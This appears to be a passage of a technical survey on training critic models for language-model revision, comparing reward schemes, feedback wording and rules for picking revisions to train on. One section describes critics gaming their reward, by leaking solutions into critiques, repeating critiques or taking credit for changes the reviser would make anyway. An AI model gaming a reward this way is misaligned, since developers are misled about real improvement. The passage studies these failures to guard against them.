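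In the reinforcement learning that followed, each critique could earn two rewards. A correct verdict earned 1. If the answer was wrong and the critic had identified it as wrong, the critique also earned the share of eight revisions that turned out right. Because revisions are expensive, Tang and colleagues trained on verdicts alone for 600 steps and on both rewards for another 300. The table gives the percentage of right answers after revision:

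| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward, then more of the same | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where the revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points. The verdict reward contributed more, partly because the reviser rewrote only the answers that the critic had rejected. With better verdicts, it revised more of the wrong answers and left more of the right ones unchanged. With a stronger reasoning model in both roles, adding the revision reward raised the AIME 2025 result by 1.2 points and slightly lowered the other two results.

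### Rewarding changes between wrong and right

A reward can also depend on where the answer started. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, used one to train the model that responds to criticism. There is no trained critic in their method. The model answers a scientific question, receives a stock comment that challenges the answer, asks for a check or expresses agreement, and then answers again. The comment's tone is no guide to whether the answer is right. The rewards are:

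| First answer | Second answer right | Second answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Right | +0.6 | −1.0 |

The penalty for an answer that stays wrong is small because the question may be too hard. When Xu and colleagues raised this penalty to 0.4, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones and corrected fewer wrong answers.

For a 9-billion-parameter model, average accuracy after the comment was 45.40% before training and 45.03% after training on the final answer's correctness alone. Distinguishing the four transitions in training raised it to 50.12%, and the complete system reached 55.59%. The last 2.59 points came from adding a separately trained model that reads the candidate answers and picks the final one. This addition also increased the share of answers that changed from right to wrong, from 1.68% to 4.58%, compared with 2.68% before training.

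The weights in the same reward table would make no difference to a critic trained with GRPO on one answer at a time. If every critique in a group concerns the same wrong answer, only two rewards are possible, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages however far apart they are. The weights matter in *ReCrit* because each group mixes right and wrong first answers.

This affects a safeguard in *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a critic for sarcasm detection in captioned images. Feedback receives +1 if the revision corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The zero is meant to discourage generic comments. But every critique in a group concerns the same draft, and only two labels are possible. The reward therefore differs from a simple reward for correct revisions only by a constant within each group,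 which the group comparison removes.

### Learning from critique utility

For answers that are not simply right or wrong, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* uses critique utility as the reward and estimates it from ten judgments per critique. The critic learns from a fixed collection of critiques instead of writing new ones as it improves.

The method starts from a target. The trained critic should earn high utility without moving too far from the original one, and a constant β sets how much movement is acceptable. The ideal critic then multiplies the original probability of each critique by exp(CU/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Yu and colleagues estimate Z by averaging exp(CU/β) over the N critiques of an answer. Training minimises the squared distance from this target:

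loss = (1/2N) Σ [ log(p_new(c_i)/p_old(c_i)) + log Z − CU(c_i)/β ]².

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the original and the trained critic give to critique c_i. Suppose, in an invented example, that four critiques have utilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and β is 1. Z is then about 1.72. The loss is zero when the best critique is 1.43 times as likely as before, the two middle ones 0.96 times and the worst 0.64 times. A smaller β would require larger changes.

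For comparison, Yu and colleagues also trained the same critics on pairs of critiques, using the one a judge preferred after reading them. The table gives critique utility out of 100. The last column, calculated for this report, subtracts direct revision's score of 72.6 from each result.

| Critic | Untrained | Trained on preferred critiques | Trained on utility | Trained on utility, minus direct revision |
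|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 | +8.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 | +9.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 | +11.7 |
| Auto-J 13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 | +6.2 |
| UltraCM 13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 | +6.2 |

Revisions guided by critics trained on preferred critiques score within two points of direct revision, so removing those critics from a pipeline would make little difference. Critics trained on utility add between 6 and 12 points. They also help the strongest reviser, Llama 3 70B, which does better with no critique than with one from a critic trained on preferred critiques.

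This is good evidence for rewarding critics for the revisions they lead to rather than for how appealing their critiques are. One model judged the training data and another judged the test, so the critics had not merely learned the test judge's preferences. The advantage also appeared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where scoring doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. Revised answers were right 70.97% of the time with a Llama 3 8B critic trained on utility, 60.79% with one trained on preferred critiques, and 54.42% with direct revision. Utility training had more judgments to learn from, but it still did better when Yu and colleagues cut the data to two critiques per answer and one revision per critique.

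### Judging the critique and the revision together

A reward based only on the revision can credit a critique for a change it never asked for. Kim and colleagues try to prevent this with TAISCORE, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. A judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the request, the first answer, the critique and the revision, and gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10:

- **Critique quality:** whether the critique is faithful to the answer, specific, important and possible to act on.
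- **Uptake:** whether the revision follows the critique.
- **Targeted gain:** whether the revision is better on the issue that the critique named.
- **Faithfulness to the request:** whether the critique and the revision both keep to what the user asked for.

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10 rather than averaging the diagnostic scores, and only this final score serves as the reward. The diagnostic scores come first because they are meant to make the judge consider each point before deciding. The judge is instructed to give a low final score if the critique is vague or if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique, and not to reward unnecessary length. In the swimming-pool example, the critic would receive little reward for revision A, which corrected a time that the critique had not mentioned.

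For revision C, the critique asked for a refund number that the reviser would almost certainly have added anyway. The judge never sees a direct revision, so it would probably give this critique a high score. A critic could therefore score well by predicting changes the reviser was already going to make. Rewarding the revision alone avoids this weakness when GRPO compares critiques of one answer, because a critique that changes nothing leads to the same revisions as the other critiques.

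Kim and colleagues trained the critic and the reviser alternately for three rounds. The reviser, Qwen3-8B, also wrote the first answers. In each round, the critic wrote four critiques per answer for 2,000 requests and learned from their scores with GRPO, while the reviser stayed fixed. The improved critic then wrote critiques for a new batch of revisions. A judge that could not see the critiques compared each revision with its first answer. The reviser then learned from 2,000 pairs in which the judge preferred the revision, using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the other. Since the pairs leave out the critique, this step teaches the model to write better first answers. The next round began with the updated reviser.

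### How much the choice of reward matters

Kim and colleagues compared rewards by training a critic with each one, in a single stage and on the same number of requests. They then trained a reviser on revisions made with each critic. The outcome-only reward gave a critique 1 if the revision was better than the first answer, 0.5 if it was equal and 0 if it was worse. The critique-only reward averaged six ratings of the critique. The first column of figures shows the gain from a single revision on WritingBench, and the other columns show how well the reviser wrote after training.

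| Critic | Gain from one revision | WritingBench | HelloBench, long texts | Key points covered in research reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained reviser) | | 72.33 | 39.14 | 71.93% |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 | 75.41 | 50.93 | 73.46% |
| Critique-only reward | +1.90 | 75.18 | 49.75 | 74.19% |
| Outcome-only reward | +2.11 | 75.63 | 45.14 | 74.37% |
| TAISCORE | +2.78 | 75.96 | 53.78 | 75.21% |
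| TAISCORE, alternating | | 76.72 | 54.62 | 76.14% |

On WritingBench, TAISCORE beats the outcome-only reward by 0.33 points and the critique-only reward by 0.78, on a 100-point scale. The reviser improved by 3.63 points with TAISCORE, 3.30 with the outcome-only reward and 3.08 with an untrained critic. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training on selected revisions, whichever critic wrote the critiques. Some of it might not require critiques at all. The most useful comparison for a builder would be a reviser trained on direct revisions selected in the same way, which Kim and colleagues did not include.

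The difference of 0.33 is about three times the standard deviation over three sets of outputs, so it is unlikely to come from random variation in wording. But all three sets came from the same trained model, and another training run might give a different result. TAISCORE beats the other rewards on all six of the paper's measures, which makes a chance result less likely. Its advantage is also clearer before the reviser is trained, when TAISCORE critiques add 1.81 points beyond the 0.97 that a direct revision gains, and outcome-only critiques add 1.14. Selecting only the preferred revisions probably narrows the gap, since it discards the failures of weaker critics.

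It is less clear that TAISCORE does better because it checks whether the revision followed the critique. TAISCORE has ten possible values, while the outcome-only reward has three, so all four critiques in a group will get the same score more often under the outcome-only reward, leaving the critic nothing to learn from that group. A ten-point outcome score would have shown whether the check or the finer scale explains the difference.

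The alternating version gained another 0.76 points from the same amount of data. Kim and colleagues attribute this gain to the critic adapting as the reviser changed. But in each round the reviser also received fresh pairs drawn from its own latest answers, which could have helped even with a fixed critic. *No More Stale Feedback* offers some support for their explanation, because there the benefit of critiques over plain second attempts grew as the critic and the agent trained together.

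A test that paired critics with a reviser they weren't trained for gives better evidence that a critic should match its reviser. With critics trained for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, the Qwen3-8B reviser scored 74.62 and 75.08 on WritingBench, below the 75.41 it scored with an untrained critic. Replacing the reviser may therefore lose all the gain from the critic's training.

People saw larger differences than the benchmark did. Three students compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system had written them, and the majority decided each prompt:

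| Comparison | Wins for the first | Ties | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAISCORE against the untrained reviser | 42 | 5 | 3 |
| TAISCORE against the untrained 120B critic | 35 | 7 | 7 |
| Alternating against single-stage TAISCORE | 36 | 8 | 5 |

A score of 35 to 7 is far from chance, although the two systems differ by only 0.55 points on WritingBench. A small but consistent difference can produce lopsided preferences. The students did not compare TAISCORE with the outcome-only reward, so the evidence for that comparison, which matters most for choosing a reward, still comes from the automatic scores.

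The reward also depends on its judge. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of untied pairs, and their top choices matched for 89.5% of requests. The agreement on pairs is more informative, because each judge could have several top choices and one in common counted as a match. If each had two tied favourites among the four, they would match 83% of the time by chance.

### How critics can earn the reward without helping

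Training will push a critic towards anything that raises its reward, and the simplest shortcut is to write the solution into the critique. CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, Kim and colleagues tell their critic not to rewrite the response, and Tang and colleagues screened their fine-tuning data for leaked answers. These measures discourage leaks at the start of training, but a critic that leaks a solution later is still rewarded for it. A direct penalty for text that the revision copies from the critique would be a stronger safeguard.

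Rewarding critiques can also encourage a model to write too many of them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes rewarding models for critiques that resemble human ones. When the reward was recall, the share of human points that the model's critiques covered, the model wrote far too many critiques and its benchmark results fell. A reward that combined recall with precision worked for a time, but later in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct outcomes fell. The remedy was to make the judge check for repetition first.

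Other safeguards limit how far a critic can exploit a judge's preferences. Yu and colleagues show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Xie, Xi, Yu and their colleagues all penalise critics for moving too far from the starting model. If the critic and reviser are trained at the same time, they may also adapt to each other in ways that make training unstable. *ProCrit* reduces this risk by keeping one model fixed while the other learns, as do Kim and colleagues.

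None of these measures detects when a critic is rewarded for improvements the reviser would have made without it. Developers can check for this by setting aside some requests and, at regular intervals during training, revising the answers to them with and without critiques. A judge that was not used in training then compares the two sets of revisions. If the reward keeps rising but the advantage of revising with critiques does not, further training is only teaching the critic to earn a higher reward.

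## Getting revisions to follow critiques and choosing which to train on

Many builders have no budget to train a critic, but they can still choose how to word the critiques the reviser sees and which revisions to keep.

### Compact and detailed critiques

A translation study from October 2026 tests the wording of feedback while holding its main content fixed. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 English sentences from UK Parliament records and 1,000 German sentences from Bundestag records. Seven open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, translated each sentence into three other languages. Each model then scored all the models' translations out of 100, including its own, and usually added comments. The model that wrote the translation received the score and any comments and revised once, but could leave the translation unchanged.

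Another copy of one of the models rewrote 29,400 of these comments in seven ways. Each version had to keep the score, the main issue and the recommendation. The detailed version kept secondary points and qualifications, while the compact version dropped them, which cut the length by more than half. The structured version used labelled fields, and the free-text version was a single paragraph. The other three had a positive, neutral or negative tone.

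In one example, a translation of a text about heart disease has two mistranslated phrases. The compact critique names both and includes a request for the translator to revise them. The detailed critique first describes what is right in the translation, then explains each error at length.

Liu and colleagues measured quality with xCOMET, a model that predicts how good a translation is from the source and the translation alone. These are the average scores out of 100:

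| Feedback the translator saw | Score after revision |
|---|---|
| Structured | 83.69 |
| Neutral tone | 83.50 |
| Free text | 83.43 |
| Compact | 83.30 |
| The evaluator's own wording | 82.13 |
| Positive tone | 81.78 |
| Negative tone | 81.69 |
| Detailed | 80.67 |
| First translations, unrevised | 83.46 |

Compact feedback outperformed detailed feedback in all 42 combinations of translator and language pair, by an average of 2.63 points (95% interval 2.26 to 3.05). It also did better under a second quality model, run on 1,008 examples. When Liu and colleagues skipped the rewriting and asked evaluators directly for short or long comments, the short ones did better by 1.15 points (0.43 to 1.85).

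Layout mattered much less. Structured feedback scored only 0.26 points above free text, and the second quality model's scores showed no difference between structured feedback and the evaluator's own wording.

It is less clear that compact feedback beats what an evaluator writes unprompted, because the two averages in the table come from different sets of translations. In a smaller test of 1,800 examples per condition, the evaluator's own wording scored 81.95 after one revision and compact feedback scored 79.4. After a second round they were almost level, at 78.8 and 78.5. It is safer to conclude that elaborate feedback does harm than that shortening feedback always helps.

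None of the feedback wordings clearly beat giving no feedback, either. A second pass without feedback raised scores by 0.39 points on 2,700 examples, while compact feedback left the average slightly below that of the unrevised translations. This was partly because the critics were prompted only for a score, so any comments they added were unrequested.

The study also measured translation quality rather than how closely revisions followed the critiques. Translators may have followed compact critiques more closely, or they may have changed less and so introduced fewer errors. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because longer comments did no worse than shorter ones within either the compact or the detailed group. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra detail may give the reviser too many things to address. That would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that revisers followed the larger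 critics' more ambitious critiques slightly less closely.

A critique can also be too short if it names a fault without a remedy. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*. A model drafts a caption for a video, a trained annotator writes a critique that says what is wrong and how to fix it, and the model revises the caption. If the new caption is still wrong, the annotator rewrites the critique and the model tries again, so the final critique is one the model was able to use. A pipeline without annotators could similarly have the critic reword any request that a judge marks as ignored.

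Another option is to discard weak critiques before revision, but this needs a good judge. *FeedEval* (2026) describes an evaluator built to rate feedback on essays. Two very small models improved essays more when revising with feedback it rated highly than with feedback it rated poorly. When GPT-5.1 rated the feedback instead, the highly rated feedback did not consistently lead to larger gains.

### Keeping the revision that follows the critique best

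Because a reviser's output varies, developers can sample several revisions from one critique and keep the best. Scheurer and colleagues did this in 2023 with summaries of Reddit posts. People wrote feedback on each summary's most important shortcoming, and a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model wrote five revisions of each summary.

The same model then chose among them. For each revision, it answered a yes-or-no question about whether the new text was better or had incorporated the feedback, and its score was

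p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

Since the answer can depend on the wording of the question, Scheurer and colleagues wrote five versions and averaged the scores. They compared this rule with two others on 200 posts, using people's rankings of the revisions. The table shows how often each rule's choice beat a revision picked at random:

| Rule for choosing among five revisions | Beats a random choice |
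|---|---|
| Longest revision | 65.0% |
| Average of the five questions | 56.0% |
| Each question alone | 50.0% to 58.0% |
| Closest in meaning to the feedback | 48.3% |

The standard errors are about 3 points, so the averaged questions are only modestly better than chance. Choosing the longest revision worked best, probably because longer summaries could cover more of the post. Scheurer and colleagues still used the averaged questions because the length rule is specific to this task and would be a bad general guide. The similarity rule had worked in their 2022 study, where they wrote the feedback themselves and often described the ideal text, but it failed on the more varied feedback from crowd workers.

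They then tested the chosen rule on 500 new posts:

| Revision | Fixes the main point of the feedback | Preferred to the first summary |
|---|---|---|
| Direct revision | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| With feedback, chosen at random from five | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| With feedback, chosen by the rule | 57.4% | 69.1% |

Selection raised adherence by 7.8 points and the win rate by 5.2. The feedback had a much larger effect on adherence (18.8 points) than on the win rate (4.5 points). Scheurer and colleagues did not select among five direct revisions, so some of the final quality advantage may come from having five attempts.

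Fine-tuning on 5,000 selected revisions produced a model whose summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The rate was 27.3% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries and 28.9% after fine-tuning on the human-written ones. The comparison did not include a model trained on direct revisions, which would have shown whether the feedback was responsible.

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao et al., 2025) selects revisions for quality, without checking whether they follow the feedback. One model writes feedback, revises the answer and judges whether the new version is better. The loop stops when the model prefers the previous version, or after ten rounds. The fifth revision beat the second 81% of the time with this check but only 33% of the time without it, so further revision without the check was making the answers worse.

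When the judge repeated its comparisons, it always agreed with its earlier choice on the first revision, but only about half the time at the stopping point, where reliability mattered most. A builder could require several votes there. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, after training on the final answers than after training on the original data (84.8% against 79.3%). Cayir and colleagues did not train a model on unjudged revisions, so how much the judge helped training is unknown.

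### Training on unchecked revisions

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the constitutional procedure with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than the 52-billion-parameter one Bai and colleagues used. Zhang fine-tuned the smaller model on about 10,000 of its own revisions without checking them, then trained it on roughly 5,000 pairs of answers in which GPT-4o had chosen the less harmful one.

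| Measure | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeed (HEx-PHI) | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first reply | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second reply | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

MT-Bench scores general helpfulness out of 10 over two turns of conversation. Over four-fifths of the drop in score was in the second reply. The trained model also ended some answers in loops of cheerful sign-offs. Zhang attributed the loops to the revisions, many of which ended in repeated emojis. This is plausible, but Zhang did not test it by retraining the model on clean revisions. The scores were measured after both stages of training, so it is unclear from them how much of the drop came from the revisions.

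A judge that checks only whether a revision follows its critique would have missed this fault, because a revision can make every requested change and still end in a row of emojis. A list of unrequested edits would catch it, and so would a simple program that counts repeated characters and sentences.

In 2026, the same author, Zhang, tried a remedy in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a student project for a Stanford course. Zhang had GPT-4o-mini remove loops, emojis, stray characters and unfinished endings from the revisions before training. It had to preserve the meaning and keep refusals equally firm. Zhang cleaned the pairs of answers for the second stage the same way.

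The project does more editing than filtering, despite its title, and it never compares a revision with its critique. Training ran smoothly, and the model's agreement with GPT-4o's preferences rose from 31.6% to 67.6%. But the project reports no results for harmful requests, MT-Bench or repetition after training. The remedy is sensible but untested, because smooth training curves can't show that the repetitive loops have gone.

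### Whether training data needs revisions that follow their critiques

The case against checking adherence is simple when the critique is thrown away. Fine-tuning on revisions makes a model more likely to write y1 in reply to x, by raising

log p(y1 | x).

The training objective does not include the critique, so two identical revisions have exactly the same effect on the model, even if one follows a good critique and the other departs from a bad one. On this view, a developer should check the revision and ignore how it was produced.

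Some recent results support this. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), models became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, and correcting some of those examples reduced the problem more than deleting them. Telling the rewriter to make the answers safe worked no measurably better than a neutral request for corrections. Kutasov and colleagues also got good training data from rewriting without a critique. Models trained on Claude's rewritten advice about ethical dilemmas misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios, compared with 19% without the rewriting step.

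The argument is weaker when the data is meant to teach a particular principle. A refusal that follows a critique about privacy may be good, but if the reviser would have refused without the critique, the principle has added nothing to the training set. Examples of good behaviour also don't show which rule they illustrate, a point researchers at Anthropic make in proposing to train models on documents about their intended principles before training them on examples. In this case, the builder has to check that the principle changed the revisions, though this can be done on a sample.

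Adherence matters more when the critiques are themselves training data, as they are in Reflect-Reasoning. *Double-Checker* (2025), for instance, trains a reasoning model on critiques followed by improved solutions. The model then learns two things at once:

log p(c | x, y0) + log p(y1 | x, y0, c).

The first term trains the model to write the critique, and the second trains it to write the revision after reading the critique. If y1 does not act on c, the second term trains the model to ignore critiques. There is evidence that models learn habits of correction from such data. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studies errors that a model would fix in someone else's text but overlooks in its own. Fine-tuning on traces that contain errors and corrections reduced this blind spot by 76%, even on mathematics, although almost none of the traces were mathematical. A model could presumably learn to ignore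 its critiques in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

Cen and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They trained an 8-billion-parameter video model on captions, critiques and labels showing which caption was better. They then repeated the training with damaged critiques, such as inaccurate ones that describe a man as wearing blue when he is wearing black. The caption score measures overlap with a reference caption, and the last column shows how often the model recognized the better of two captions.

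| Training data | Caption score | Better caption recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 12.0 | 50.9% |
| With inaccurate critiques | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| With incomplete critiques | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| With critiques that offer no fix | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| With accurate, complete critiques | 18.2 | 89.8% |

Damaging the critiques removed most of the benefit of the extra data. For captions, the model still did no worse than with training on captions alone, but it did do worse, scoring 10.9, when trained with critiques that Gemini 2.5 Pro invented without seeing the video. The first row also lacks the labels, so it is not a perfect baseline. The experiment damaged the critiques rather than the revisions, so it shows the harm from a mismatch but not the harm from a reviser that ignores good advice.

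Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on answers that turned down an unethical shortcut reduced misbehaviour more when the answers also discussed the ethical reasons. The rate fell from 22% to 15% without the reasons and to about 3% with them. These reasons were part of the answers, not separate critiques. Still, if a model learns from reasons, a critique is poor training data when it is presented as the reason for a change it did not cause.

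In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model without a critique to predict each word as the same model would with one. If the critique doesn't change the predictions, the model learns nothing from it. Before training, they keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. They use the second check because a revision may be correct for reasons unrelated to the critique. However, this check judges only the critique's content, so a relevant critique of an answer that the model would have fixed anyway still passes.

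Developers who discard their critiques can therefore judge most revisions on quality alone. Those who train on critiques, show them as explanations or want to teach a specific principle need to check whether each revision follows its critique.

### An acceptance rule for pairs

For a critique and revision that will be used together, four tests are enough in most cases:

1. **The critique is valid.** Every fault it names is real, and it makes at least one request.
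2. **The revision meets every request.** Partial repairs fail.
3. **There is no regression.** New clutter, such as repeated sign-offs, also counts as a failure.
4. **The revision is better than a direct revision.** The reviser writes four direct revisions of the same answer, and the critiqued revision has to beat all of them.

The fourth test needs several direct revisions because, even if the critique made no difference, the critiqued revision would beat a single direct revision about half the time. It would beat every one of four direct revisions only about a fifth of the time. The direct revisions should also go through as many passes as the critiqued one, because an extra pass was enough to reverse the judge's preference in tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues.

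Critiques that correctly find nothing wrong need separate treatment, since they give the reviser nothing to act on. If the reviser left the answer alone, the critique and revision are worth keeping as a training pair. Without such pairs, a model would learn to change the answer after every critique.

Suppose that 1,000 pairs go through the four tests, all with critiques that ask for changes. Every figure in this example is invented.

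| Test | Pairs tested | Rejected | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid critique | 1,000 | 180 | 820 |
| Every request met | 820 | 290 | 530 |
| No regression | 530 | 80 | 450 |
| Better than four direct revisions | 450 | 240 | 210 |

Only 210 pairs remain. If none of the critiques had made any difference, about 90 of the 450 pairs that reached the last test would have passed it by luck. The critiques therefore seem to have helped, but a fair number of the accepted pairs probably passed by chance. Running the test that takes the most work last means the reviser writes 1,800 direct revisions instead of 4,000.

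A builder who trains only on revisions can keep many more. All 450 that passed the first three tests are improvements, and where a direct revision was better, the builder can use it instead of the critiqued one. If 120 of the 290 revisions that missed a request and 60 of the 180 that followed an invalid critique still improved the answer without a regression, the builder has 630 usable revisions, three times the number of usable pairs.

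The tests depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge catches four in five regressions and rejected 80, it missed about 20, which are still among the 450 remaining revisions. Reading a random sample of the accepted pairs will give a rough estimate of how many it missed.

The rule can also change the balance between principles, because some requests are easier to carry out than others. If 30% of pairs pass for a principle against insults but only 5% pass for one against condescension, equal numbers of critiques will yield six times as many training examples for the first. The builder should record the acceptance rate for each principle and generate more pairs for those with low rates.
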